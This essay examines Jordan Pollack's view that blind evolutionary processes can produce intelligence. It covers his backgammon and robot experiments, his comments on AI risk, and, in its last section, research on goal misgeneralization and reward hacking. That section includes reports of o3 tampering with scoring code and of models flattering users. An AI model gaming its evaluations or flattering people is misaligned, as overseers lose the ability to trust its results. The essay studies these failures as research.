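# Jordan Pollack's theory of intelligence without minds and the arguments over AI risk

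## Pollack's case that intelligence does not need a mind

Jordan Pollack is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at Brandeis University. He holds that mindless processes, above all biological evolution, produced nature's most capable designs, and that research in artificial intelligence (AI) should study those processes instead of copying human thought. Writers on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it, also reason a good deal about such processes. Some worry that these processes produce abilities and aims nobody intended, and many expect a very capable AI to act as an agent, a system that chooses its actions because it expects them to bring about its goals. Pollack and these writers do not appear to have answered one another in print.

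According to his Brandeis University biography, Pollack earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1987, taught at Ohio State University from 1988 to 1994 and then moved to Brandeis, where his laboratory was called Dynamical and Evolutionary Machine Organization, or DEMO. He worked on neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights), robotics and artificial life. The Santa Fe Institute (2018) describes artificial life as a field that tries to understand living systems from the bottom up, through computer models, robots and chemistry. The International Society for Artificial Life (2017) gave him its lifetime achievement award.

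### Optimization without foresight

Optimization is the search for a design that scores well on some measure. It is blind when the process keeps whatever scores better, without foresight or any understanding of why one design beats another. Natural selection is the standard example. In *Software Is a Cultural Solvent*, an interview for the website Edge, Pollack (2001) used the example of flight. Some animals had appendages that helped them jump further or keep their balance, and these eventually led to flight, though nothing in evolution aimed at it.

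An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that works the same way. To design a light, strong bridge, the program starts with a population of candidate bridges, most of them terrible, and scores each one in a simulation. It copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the worse ones, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The program contains no theory of bridges. In coevolution, the candidates are scored by competing against each other, so the test gets harder as they improve and nobody has to write the harder test.

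In *Mindless Intelligence*, an article in IEEE Intelligent Systems, Pollack (2006) wrote that AI had stalled "because of its preoccupation with simulating the human mind" and could recover by studying intelligence in natural systems, outside the mind. The article's keywords include "ectomental", his word for this kind of intelligence, along with evolution, self-organization and embryogenesis (the growth of an embryo).

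In its strongest form, Pollack's argument is that human reasoning is one late product of a more general process that works without understanding. An embryo builds a working nervous system without understanding how one works, and evolution produced the embryo's developmental process without understanding anything. On this view, a field that models itself on human reasoning has chosen the hardest thing to copy and passed over the only process known to have produced it. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a mind can still accept most of this, because the practical advice is about which process to imitate.

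### The argument from complexity

Pollack explains the reasoning behind the advice most clearly in the 2001 interview and in a short essay that followed it, *AI Will Arise* (Pollack, 2007), also for Edge. He argues that teams of human programmers can only manage software up to a certain size, beyond which it becomes too tangled for any company to control, and that a living mind is far more complex than anything under that limit. Yet minds exist, so some process can build things that complex, and that process had no designer. He concludes that AI researchers should focus on the process that can design brains, rather than on simulating human mental faculties or even understanding the brain. He expects sentience to come from a successful copy of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex designs without levelling off.

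Pollack's figures changed over time. In 2001 he estimated that the biggest programs anyone can build have about ten million lines of code, and that a creature, an ecosystem or a brain is equivalent to ten billion, a thousand times more. In 2007 he put the ceiling for programs between ten million and a hundred million lines and a sentient animal mind at tens of billions, a gap of a few hundredfold to several thousandfold. He returned to ten billion in an interview for BrandeisNOW's *Professor Jordan Pollack recognized for outstanding contributions to computer science* (2017). The figures are illustrations more than measurements, so these changes do little to weaken his argument.

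The larger number is the weak point, because nobody knows how to express a mind in lines of code. Pollack reached his 2007 figure by analogy with the "tens of billions" of cells in a body, but a human body has tens of trillions; tens of billions is closer to the number of neurons in a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into some 750 megabytes, or fewer than twenty million lines at forty characters a line. By Pollack's own 2007 estimate, human engineers can still manage a program of that size. The gap therefore almost closes if the genome is the program that evolution wrote. The comparison could instead be with the grown brain, much of whose complexity came from development and learning. Pollack's interest in embryogenesis suggests he would prefer this second reading, but then engineers would have to copy growing up as well as natural selection.

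There is also a gap in the last step of Pollack's argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the evolution of human intelligence shows that evolutionary algorithms are one way to produce intelligence, but not that they are the only way or the easiest. They were discussing other authors' evolutionary arguments that AI is feasible, but the point applies equally to Pollack's.

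### A backgammon player from mutation and self-play

Pollack's laboratory tested how much a very weak method could do. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM had written TD-Gammon, a neural network that became one of the world's best backgammon players after playing millions of games against itself. It used temporal difference learning, a rule that repeatedly adjusts the program's estimate of who will win towards the estimate it makes one move later. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that this rule contributed less to the program's success than the game itself and the self-play, and they tested the idea by removing the rule.

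Their network had 3,980 weights, all set to zero at the start. To pick a move, the program listed every legal move, had the network rate each resulting position and chose the highest. To learn, it added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a mutant, which then played the champion. At first a winning mutant simply took the champion's place. Play improved quickly and then stalled, because a weaker player could win a few dice games by luck. So Pollack and Blair had the two play each sequence of dice twice, with the order of play reversed, and moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards those of a winning mutant. They also made the test harder during the run, requiring a mutant to win three games out of four early on, five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000.

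After 100,000 generations the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best player they evolved won about 45%. That is remarkable for a method that only makes random changes to numbers and keeps score. The method was also fragile. When they repeated the run ten times on the same schedule, only one player was competitive, because the standard for mutants had risen before the other nine were ready. When they tied the standard to how often mutants were winning, all ten became competitive, though not quite as good as the original.

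Pollack and Blair also trained networks against a fixed opponent instead of against themselves, which shows what coevolution added. A weak opponent gave a fast start that soon tapered off, and a strong one gave a very slow start. Using the champion as its own opponent worked better than any of the fixed opponents, apparently because it always supplied an opponent of about the right strength. The game also helped, because the dice push play into positions that neither side would have sought out. As long as the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, each player's chance of winning tends to stay between about 15% and 85%, so there is nearly always something to learn from the next move. Many games lack these features, and in them self-play can keep repeating familiar play without improving.

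Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, called it surprising that the method worked at all, but disputed Pollack and Blair's conclusion that they had roughly matched his 1992 network. He tested that network, which had almost the same architecture as theirs, and it won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the difference between the two networks at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale of human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, he reached 41% and found the weights still so small that the network could compute only a linear function of its inputs. He suspected that mutation was missing everything about the game that depends on combinations of inputs.

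Tesauro has the stronger argument about credit, because the learning rule plainly mattered. But his result does not show that evolution must stop at 45%. Azaria and Sipper (2005) evolved whole backgammon strategies as programs, and their best one won 62.4% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. They too found that letting the candidates play each other worked better than training them against a fixed teacher.

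Pollack and Blair left only the weights to blind optimization. They supplied the rules, the code that lists legal moves, the way of describing a position to the network (including a unit that signals when the endgame has begun), the size of the network, and winning as the measure of success. They also fixed the procedure when they saw runs fail.

### Robots that nobody drew

The second experiment made Pollack's laboratory famous. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved robot bodies and their controllers together, then had a machine build the results. The parts were bars, ball joints, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons to drive the motors. Each run began with 200 empty designs, with no bars or neurons. Random changes added a bar, split one, altered a length or connected a neuron to a motor. The score was the distance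 a robot's centre of mass moved across a simulated plane during twelve cycles of its neural network.

Movement usually took several tens of generations to appear, since it needs at least a neuron with a changing output and a connection from that neuron to a motor. After 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations, the better machines had about twenty parts and moved by ratcheting, dragging themselves or crawling. One had a symmetrical body, although the code neither required nor rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical machines travel straighter and so end up further from their starting point.

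A commercial 3D printer then produced three of the designs in plastic. One moved 38.4 centimetres (adjusted for its smaller scale), almost exactly the 38.5 it had moved in simulation. The second moved 22.5 centimetres, against 59.6 in simulation, and the third 23.4, against 85.1. They moved by the same mechanisms as in simulation, but their limbs slipped because the simulator modelled friction inaccurately.

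HPCwire (2000) reported that the team gave the computer only the parts it would work with, the physics of the environment and the goal of moving. Lipson and Pollack say that, apart from snapping in the motors, the human work was specifying the universe the machines could occupy in the simulation. That was still a lot of human input, since people chose the parts, wrote the physics, designed the generic joints and made distance the measure of success. But they had no theory of how a robot made of bars should walk, and the search produced the designs. The machines had no sensors, so they could not react to their surroundings, and with twenty parts they were still very far from having a mind.

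### What deep learning does to the thesis

Deep learning offers a much larger test than either experiment. Engineers no longer write the inner workings of an advanced AI system. They write a program that trains a neural network by gradient descent. The program calculates which direction of change in each of the network's billions of weights would reduce a measured error, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. The process has no foresight, yet it produces systems more complex than anything a team could have written by hand. Pollack was right, earlier than most, that direct programming would not produce such systems.

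Other parts of the history count against Pollack's case. Gradient descent is blind in that it never looks ahead, but it calculates a helpful direction before each change, whereas a mutation is a change in a random direction, one of thousands, that has to be tested afterwards. Tesauro's comparison showed the difference on two nearly identical networks, and he raised the possibility that several thousand weights were too many to evolve by random mutation. Current networks have millions of times as many weights.

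Pollack advised the field to look for intelligence outside the human mind. The language models that ended the stall, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, begin by learning to predict an enormous body of text that people wrote. Nobody programmed a theory of the mind into them, which was the approach he attacked, but it is hard to call them ectomental when so much of what they absorbed came from human minds. Their training is also not open-ended in his sense, because it pushes them towards better scores on measures that people have chosen.

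A defender of Pollack could answer that nobody has yet tried evolution on nature's scale. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would need. They multiplied 10^19 living insects by about 10^5 neurons each, then added a factor of ten for other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of evolution with that many neurons, within one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. (Their listed inputs multiply out to a low end of about 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 per second, and they judged that even another century of hardware progress at the usual pace would not close the gap.

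The estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could raise it a great deal. But an engineer could also avoid some of evolution's waste. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, much of it involved things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, with no good way of telling which. Pollack's programme depends on that unknown number. He wanted to find principles that would make it unnecessary to replay natural history neuron by neuron, and in 2007 he thought his laboratory had identified some that were missing from existing programs.

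Shulman and Bostrom also point out that any creature that wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if the odds were one in 10^1000. Evolution's success on Earth could therefore have been luck, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks that the process reliably produces minds. They think other evidence from the history of life, such as abilities that evolved more than once, partly answers this doubt.

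### Evolutionary search with a language model

Evolutionary algorithms have come back in a form that Pollack's early work did not anticipate. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, each a candidate solution to a problem. A language model reads some of the better ones and proposes changes, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best go back into the population. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, describes this loop as mimicking natural selection. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and provably correct new algorithms among AlphaEvolve's results.

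The selecting half of this process is still blind, because the evaluator scores a program without any understanding of why it earned that score. Selection also contributes to the result, which supports Pollack's case. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a language model asked for a finished algorithm in one go often produces plausible code that fails when run, and that discoveries of this kind build up over many steps.

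In 2001 Pollack complained that random strings of machine code are 99.9% useless, while random mixtures of organic chemicals are full of possibilities. A language model largely removes this obstacle to variation, because its changes are guesses informed by a vast amount of human code. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tested how good such guesses are. They analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, picked 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score, and gave a language model the prompt from each moment ten more times. In the median case every new program ran. Almost none was identical to the original program, yet the median one recovered 76% of the original score. Each prompt had already led to a success once, so the figure overstates how well the method usually works, but random mutation of code would come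 nowhere near it.

Evolution also seems to work better when more knowledge goes into the variation. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents a system that researches a problem before it changes any code. The system clearly outperformed evolution alone.

These systems still rely partly on blind trial and error. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numbers, even though structural changes were more likely to raise a program's score. On the mathematical problems, they took programs from the middle of a run and applied an ordinary number-tuning routine with 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the best score the full evolutionary run reached. Part of what looks like invention in these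 systems is therefore the tuning of a design found early on.

AlphaEvolve's search combines mindless selection with variation that carries a great deal of human knowledge, and that knowledge appears to account for much of its speed. The search is also not the open-ended process Pollack wanted. People write the problem and the scoring function for each run, and the search can select only for a better score on that problem. On his web page, Pollack distinguishes ordinary optimization from open-ended innovation among self-interested learners, and says the second is still some way off.

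## What Pollack has said about AI danger and the singularity

Pollack spoke about AI danger in the 2001 Edge interview because the interviewer asked him about other people's warnings. The best known of these had come a year earlier from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He traced his alarm to the day in 1998 when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

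Programmers argued about the essay at once. In April 2000 the technology news site Slashdot invited its readers to question Pollack, and several of the questions in *Ask Jordan Pollack About AI* were about Joy. One reader thought the fear outlandish but wanted an expert to explain what would prevent an "evil" AI. Another asked how anyone could be sure that an AI able to alter itself would stay benevolent. A sceptic asked why people expected computers to change suddenly from stupid to intelligent once they had enough power, as if intelligence were a phase transition like water boiling. Pollack's answers appeared on the site within a week and dealt partly with his plan for trading software licences. Searches have not turned up a reply to the questions about Joy, so it is unclear whether he gave one.

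### The 2001 interview

The interviewer brought up the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who thought twenty-first-century technology would threaten humanity far more than any natural hazard. Rees feared, among other things, tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. Pollack agreed with Rees and Joy that there were risks, especially from artificial chemistries, genetically engineered species and "micro-weaponry", but he thought the risks from pollution, disease and war were much greater. He called poverty and desperation triggers for catastrophe.

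He gave no figures or time span for this ranking. Pollution, disease and war kill people every year, whereas Rees and Joy were worried about human extinction. A reader could therefore accept Pollack's ranking for the next ten years and still agree with Joy about the next hundred. The categories also overlap, since an engineered germ would cause disease and people would use micro-weapons in a war.

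Pollack was more definite about robots. His laboratory's machines had appeared on the front page of the New York Times the previous August, under a headline about a robot that makes its own robots. He rejected that description and said runaway copying is impractical at the scale of motors and plastic bars. No robot, he said, would "eat an old fax machine to make babies" or control the factories and natural resources it needed to manufacture itself.

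Pollack was clearly right about his own plastic crawling robots, which could not have made the printer and the computer that produced them. His remark about factories is weaker, because it depends on what companies choose to automate, and no law of physics prevents them from letting a machine run a factory. His answer also doesn't cover software, which can copy itself using very few resources.

The one AI catastrophe Pollack considered possible involved software. He saw "a very slight risk" that networked servers and routers would become self-aware through the sheer amount of their combined computing time. He called this phase transition "the terminator hypothesis", after the films in which a military computer network wakes up and attacks humanity. He said that nobody understands how billions of neurons become a coherent personality, so nobody knows whether a million servers could organize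 themselves. He had once proposed to the Pentagon that it monitor communications and power networks for signs of artificial life, as the SETI project listens for signals from other civilizations.

Not knowing how minds arise is a reason to keep watch, but it doesn't justify calling the risk very slight. Someone who has no idea whether something can happen has no basis for a low estimate either.

Pollack's theory would have given him a better argument. If minds come from evolution, there is no particular reason to expect a million servers passing email around to become one, because nothing is selecting among versions of the network. He did not make this argument, perhaps because he also thought of computer time as a form of energy. Elsewhere in the interview he describes his experiments as chemical reactions in software that use computer time and create structure. In that view, a very large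 amount of computer time might produce something without anyone's help.

The same theory also suggests looking at computer viruses and at the software that laboratories like Pollack's set out to evolve. Viruses copy themselves, and their writers keep the versions that get past defences. Of the things running on computers in 2001, viruses and evolved software came closest to the process that Pollack credits with producing minds. He did not draw this inference from his theory himself.

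Pollack's own work raises a difficulty for his proposal to the Pentagon. In the interview he describes a 1991 paper in which he and John Kolen examined what an observer can infer about a machine's internal computation by watching it operate. They concluded that the complexity an observer finds in a physical system depends partly on the observer's choices. Astronomers looking for other civilizations can search for narrow radio signals that no known natural source produces. Pollack did not name an equivalent sign of life in a power grid, and his paper gives some reason to expect that two observers would disagree about whether they had found life there.

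Self-awareness is also an odd warning sign of harm, because a program can do great damage without it. Pollack knew this, since he went on to say that in the near term, viruses written in Visual Basic and spread through Microsoft's email software were a far more serious threat to critical infrastructure than nanomachines or the Terminator.

Later in the interview, Pollack said the greatest threat to the human condition was "not my cheaper robots, but the end of property". A printed book combined the words, the paper and a licence to keep, lend or resell the copy. Software companies had separated these, so customers who thought they were buying a program were only paying for permission to use it, on terms the seller could change with the next version. In *Should the right to own property be preserved?*, Pollack (2001) called ownership the most fundamental human right and blamed the software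 industry for attacking it, where an earlier generation would have blamed the followers of Karl Marx.

Pollack compared the end of property only with cheap special-purpose robots, which hardly anyone feared. He did not say where a machine more capable than people would rank on the list, so the comparison does not show that he considered AI a lesser danger than software licensing.

### Sales software and sentience

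By 2007 Pollack was looking forward to machine sentience. When Edge asked its contributors what they were optimistic about, he answered that machines would one day be intelligent enough to treat as living creatures. He expected three lines of development to meet.

One line was the animated figure on a web page that greets customers and tries to sell them something. Pollack predicted that these figures would enter "a positive feedback loop" as people programmed them to exploit human psychological weaknesses. Once a virtual human sold life insurance or securities effectively, it would earn back its cost, which was his test of economic viability for any robot. Another line was the animatronic toy, a mechanical puppet that would eventually become cheap through mass production. The best sales software could then run in a cheap humanoid body and begin to replace the staff of car showrooms and furniture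 stores. These "saledroids" would still be empty puppets, he wrote, unless low-wage workers operated them over broadband. In his view, sentience had to come from the remaining line, the successful copy of open-ended evolution.

The passage about sales software is the most worrying in either text, though Pollack does not seem worried. He describes a market that rewards programs for exploiting people's weaknesses, and he counts its success as progress towards intelligent machines. In his account programmers build in the exploitation, but his theory suggests that they would not need to. A company can try many versions of a sales pitch and keep whichever sells more, without ever learning which weakness it exploits. That would be blind optimization with revenue as the score. Pollack had spent years showing how far such a process could go in backgammon, but he did not make the connection here.

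The essay ends with a joke that sentience, once it arrives, will "happily reside" in the puppets and earn its living selling used cars. Pollack's theory does not support the joke's assumption that an evolved mind would want the job. Natural selection gave animals wants of their own, and he offers no reason why a copy of the process would produce a mind content to sell cars. He also does not ask whether a machine that people ought to treat as a living creature would be free to refuse the work.

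Eight years later, when Edge asked about thinking machines, other contributors discussed what such machines would want. Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, expected machines to go on evolving "according to our needs", because they lack the bodies and emotions that shape human thought. In the same collection, the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin imagined machines that control their own supply of electricity and bandwidth and are responsible for their own survival. They argued that the machines that survived would be those with a goal of increasing their own efficiency, and that competition for resources could then lead them to form alliances and develop something like a self. They hoped self-awareness might lead such machines to protect people, or at least not to harm them, but doubted that anyone could expect very smart machines to show more empathy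 than many humans do.

Tracy and Laurin's argument depends on people first giving up control of the machines' resources. Pollack's saledroids, which have to earn their own upkeep, are already partly outside that control.

### How the forecasts turned out

Pollack was calm about robots partly because he thought capable ones were far off. In 2001 he put general-purpose humanoid robots centuries away, mostly for economic reasons. He argued that engineers are expensive and that a robot sold in small numbers can never earn back their salaries. In his example, ten people earning $100,000 a year spend five years designing a robot that sells ten copies, and he said each copy would have to cost $10 million. The salaries actually come to $5 million, or $500,000 a copy, but that is still too expensive for most uses, so the error does not damage his argument. He proposed having software design the robots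 instead.

He also used a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of a product nobody would buy, because it would cost perhaps $5,000 when an ordinary one cost $100. The following year iRobot began selling the Roomba for about $200, and the company went on to sell tens of millions of robots. Pollack was right that the successful household robot would be a simple machine for a single job, but wrong that there was no mass market to pay for the engineers. He also hoped that an industry in which software designs and builds simple robots to order would have some impact by 2010, but no such industry had appeared by then.

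"Centuries" now looks far too long for humanoids as well. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid called Neo. A person could operate it remotely for chores it had not yet learned, much like the puppets run over broadband in Pollack's essay. Being on sale doesn't show that Neo is as useful as a hired person, which was the standard he set in 2001. But progress came much faster than he expected, partly because engineers now train much of the software that controls such robots instead of writing it by hand, a change he should have liked.

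His prediction about malicious code held up better. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread across the internet within minutes, left many Bank of America customers unable to use its cash machines and disabled a safety display at a nuclear power station in Ohio, whose reactor was shut down at the time. In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Neither relied on the email viruses he named, but both fit his broader claim that ordinary bad software would do damage well before self-aware networks did. He limited that claim to the near term. Attackers have since begun using AI to find flaws and write code, so the two dangers he ranked are no longer separate and his comparison is somewhat less useful.

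The forecast about sales software has partly come true. Companies use chatbots to sell, and online sellers routinely show different customers different versions of a page or message and keep the one that earns more. This process did not need the puppets, because customers buy from software on a screen.

Pollack's fears about ownership have also largely come true. Many people now rent their music, films and software by subscription, and in 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the Kindles of customers who had bought them.

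### What he has not been found to say

Neither the interview nor the 2007 essay discusses the singularity, in the sense of a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve AI systems. The essay describes a financial feedback loop, in which software that sells well brings in money to develop better sales software. In 2001 Pollack spoke of "having software which actually invents" and compared it with computer chess as a challenge to what people think of as human. But the inventions he had in mind were robots, and he did not suggest that the software might invent a better version of itself.

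Pollack expresses no more alarm on his undated home page, where he says he advises companies on how to limit their expectations for AI in products and services. This suggests that he saw exaggerated hopes as a practical problem for his clients.

Searches found no reply from Pollack to Edge's 2015 question, and no statement from him since 2022 on language models, the singularity or alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend). He may still have made such statements. His known remarks on risk therefore predate the systems that most of the current argument is about, and they cannot show whether those systems changed his mind.

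## Whether blind optimization produces abilities and aims nobody intended

One of the main arguments for worrying about AI shares Pollack's premise that a process can produce capable designs without understanding them. Training adjusts a system until it behaves well in the situations it meets during training. Many different inner workings can produce the same good behaviour, and nothing in the process favours the one the makers had in mind. Those workings may lead to different behaviour in new situations, and the makers may find that the system has abilities or aims they never chose.

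Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which describes modern AI as "grown, not crafted". *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that AIs violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions. Pollack had long recommended growing software in roughly this sense.

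*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument an early technical form. It distinguishes the purpose a system is trained for from any goal the system itself pursues. Training searches for weights that let an image classifier make few errors, but the classifier does not search for anything. Training could also produce a network that runs its own search for whatever scores well on some internal criterion. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the network's criterion to match what its makers want.

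### A hundred game controllers

Selection can fail to separate a wanted aim from an unwanted one when both earn the same score. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has 100 controllers for a video game in which a character runs through a level and scores by reaching a coin. Sixty always go right, and the other forty head for the coin wherever it is. In every training level the coin is at the far right, so all 100 reach it and get full marks.

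The algorithm keeps the best 50 and copies each once. Since all the scores are tied, it chooses at random, and on average it keeps 30 right-goers and 20 coin-seekers, which become 60 and 40 again. More rounds don't help. If no new kinds appear, one kind will eventually take over by chance, and the right-goers have a 60% chance of being that kind, because the odds depend only on their starting share.

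If the coin is now placed at random in each level, and the right-goers run into it by accident a quarter of the time, the coin-seekers still score 100%, the right-goers score 25%, and the group's average falls to 55%. The right-goers still jump over obstacles as well as before. Nobody could have predicted the drop from the training scores alone.

Selection starts to favor the coin-seekers over the right-goers once the coin is moved in some training levels, but somebody has to think of moving it. If the coin is somewhere else in just 2% of the levels, the right-goers score 98.5% on average and the coin-seekers score 100%. In a large population where controllers leave copies in proportion to their scores, that difference cuts the right-goers' share from 60% to 1% in about 330 rounds.

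Gradient descent usually trains one network rather than a population, so the 60 and the 40 would represent how easily training arrives at each kind of controller.

### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a very similar test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a game called CoinRun. The player has to get past enemies and obstacles, and the game generates its levels automatically, so a program cannot succeed by memorizing them. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding some results of its actions, and here the only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the program still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, usually going past the coin.

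In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. Some researchers expect this where a substitute aim is easier to learn than the real one or brings more frequent rewards.

When coins were placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the program went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Varied training was less effective in a maze game, where the program learned to fetch cheese from the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a wider area in training, the program kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

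In another of their games, the program earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the program still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

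These programs may not have had much of an aim. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, compared the standard trained program with one that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The trained program did only 3.63% better, and avoiding monsters and lava might account for the whole difference. In one level it ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A habit of moving right explains most of this behaviour. A habit is less alarming than an aim, because a program with only a habit will not look for a way around whatever blocks it.

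Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction precise. They ask whether a program's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule with no goal. If the program scores badly but the reward explanation makes its path more probable on average, they count it as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, where they could calculate both probabilities, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger systems. A high probability also means only that a goal predicts the path well, not that the program represents the goal or expects to reach it.

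A further test suggests that the idea of a single hidden aim is too simple. The training method has one component that chooses moves and another that estimates how much reward is coming. In CoinRun, the estimates were highest at the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it went straight through in all 114 trials, leaving the place where the estimated reward was highest.

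### High scores for the wrong reasons

In CoinRun the reward was correct, because people did want the program to get the coin. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to track. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat race that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

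Evolutionary algorithms also produce behavior nobody intended. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed in the 1990s, some became tall and rigid and fell over, which made them move quickly for a moment. Lipson and Pollack's robots did crawl, but they only had to end up in a different place to score.

Language models have made the problem more practical. In 2025 the testing organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research problems, for example by tampering with the code that timed its programs. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of runs. METR thought the rate was higher on the research problems because the model could read all of the scoring code there. The tests show a capable system trying to raise its score instead of doing the task, but they do not show how it learned to cheat, because METR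 tested a finished model.

Pollack's laboratory also had evidence that scores can mislead. In 1998 Sevan Ficici and Pollack studied coevolving players that stop improving and settle into what they called mediocre stable states. In their game, one player produces a string of ones and zeros and another tries to predict it. If the producer is rewarded for being predictable, it can produce nothing but ones. If it is rewarded only for being unpredictable, it can produce something close to noise. The predictor learns little in either case. Ficici and Pollack proposed adding a third player, so that the producer had to be predictable to a friendly partner and unpredictable to a hostile one.

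The same thing can happen in ordinary games. Two players who both avoid risk may draw every time, and a mutant that tries a riskier style will probably lose at first, so selection removes it before it gets good. Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, used coevolution to improve greatly on the best known results for a problem about cellular automata (grids of cells that each change according to their neighbours), but they reported several obstacles to continuous progress.

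A mediocre stable state resembles reward hacking, although Pollack does not appear to have made the comparison. In both, a good score no longer indicates the ability it was supposed to measure. But the coevolving players end up less capable than their makers hoped, whereas the worry in AI safety is about very capable systems that use their abilities for aims their makers did not intend. Ficici and Pollack's result supports only the more modest claim that selection can produce players that pass its test but lack the intended ability.

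### The analogy with human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on biology to explain how unwanted aims arise. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of their supplement, begins with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter, food and reproduction could plan to store nuts, but its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel had a brain capable of that. Natural selection instead produced a compulsion to hoard nuts. The compulsion works well enough, although the few studies they mention suggest squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of what they hide.

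They explain human tastes similarly. A liking for sugar was an easy substitute for a concept of nutrition, and it served people well until they learned to make sweets. Langosco and colleagues use the same analogy, noting that people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. The substitutes also give feedback much sooner, within a day for a meal rather than the decades it takes to have a grandchild.

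According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people who train AI act as natural selection does, not as an engineer does. They give the example of two aims, helping users and getting users to say they were helped. Both fit the training data equally well, they write, and current models have learned the second, which is why some flatter people. This seems closer to reward hacking than to the coin example. If users approved of flattering answers, flattery sometimes scored higher than honesty, so the two aims scored differently in training, and training favoured the wrong one.

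The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues mainly against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods for aligning AI stop working. He attributes the leap that humans made to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain may make more than a billion small adjustments in twenty years, but what it learned is lost when the person dies. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. By Pope's estimate, even if only one ten-thousandth of it survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He argues that AI training has no comparable waste to remove.

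Pope's objection to the argument about aims is more relevant here. Evolution adjusted genes, which set up a brain and its rewards, and the brain then learned for a lifetime without correction from evolution. Engineers, by contrast, adjust the network itself. Everyone alive today also learned from scratch in the modern world, so evolution did not train them in one environment and then move them to another. Pope therefore compares ancient and modern people to two separate training runs on different data, whereas a model released after training is the same system operating in new conditions.

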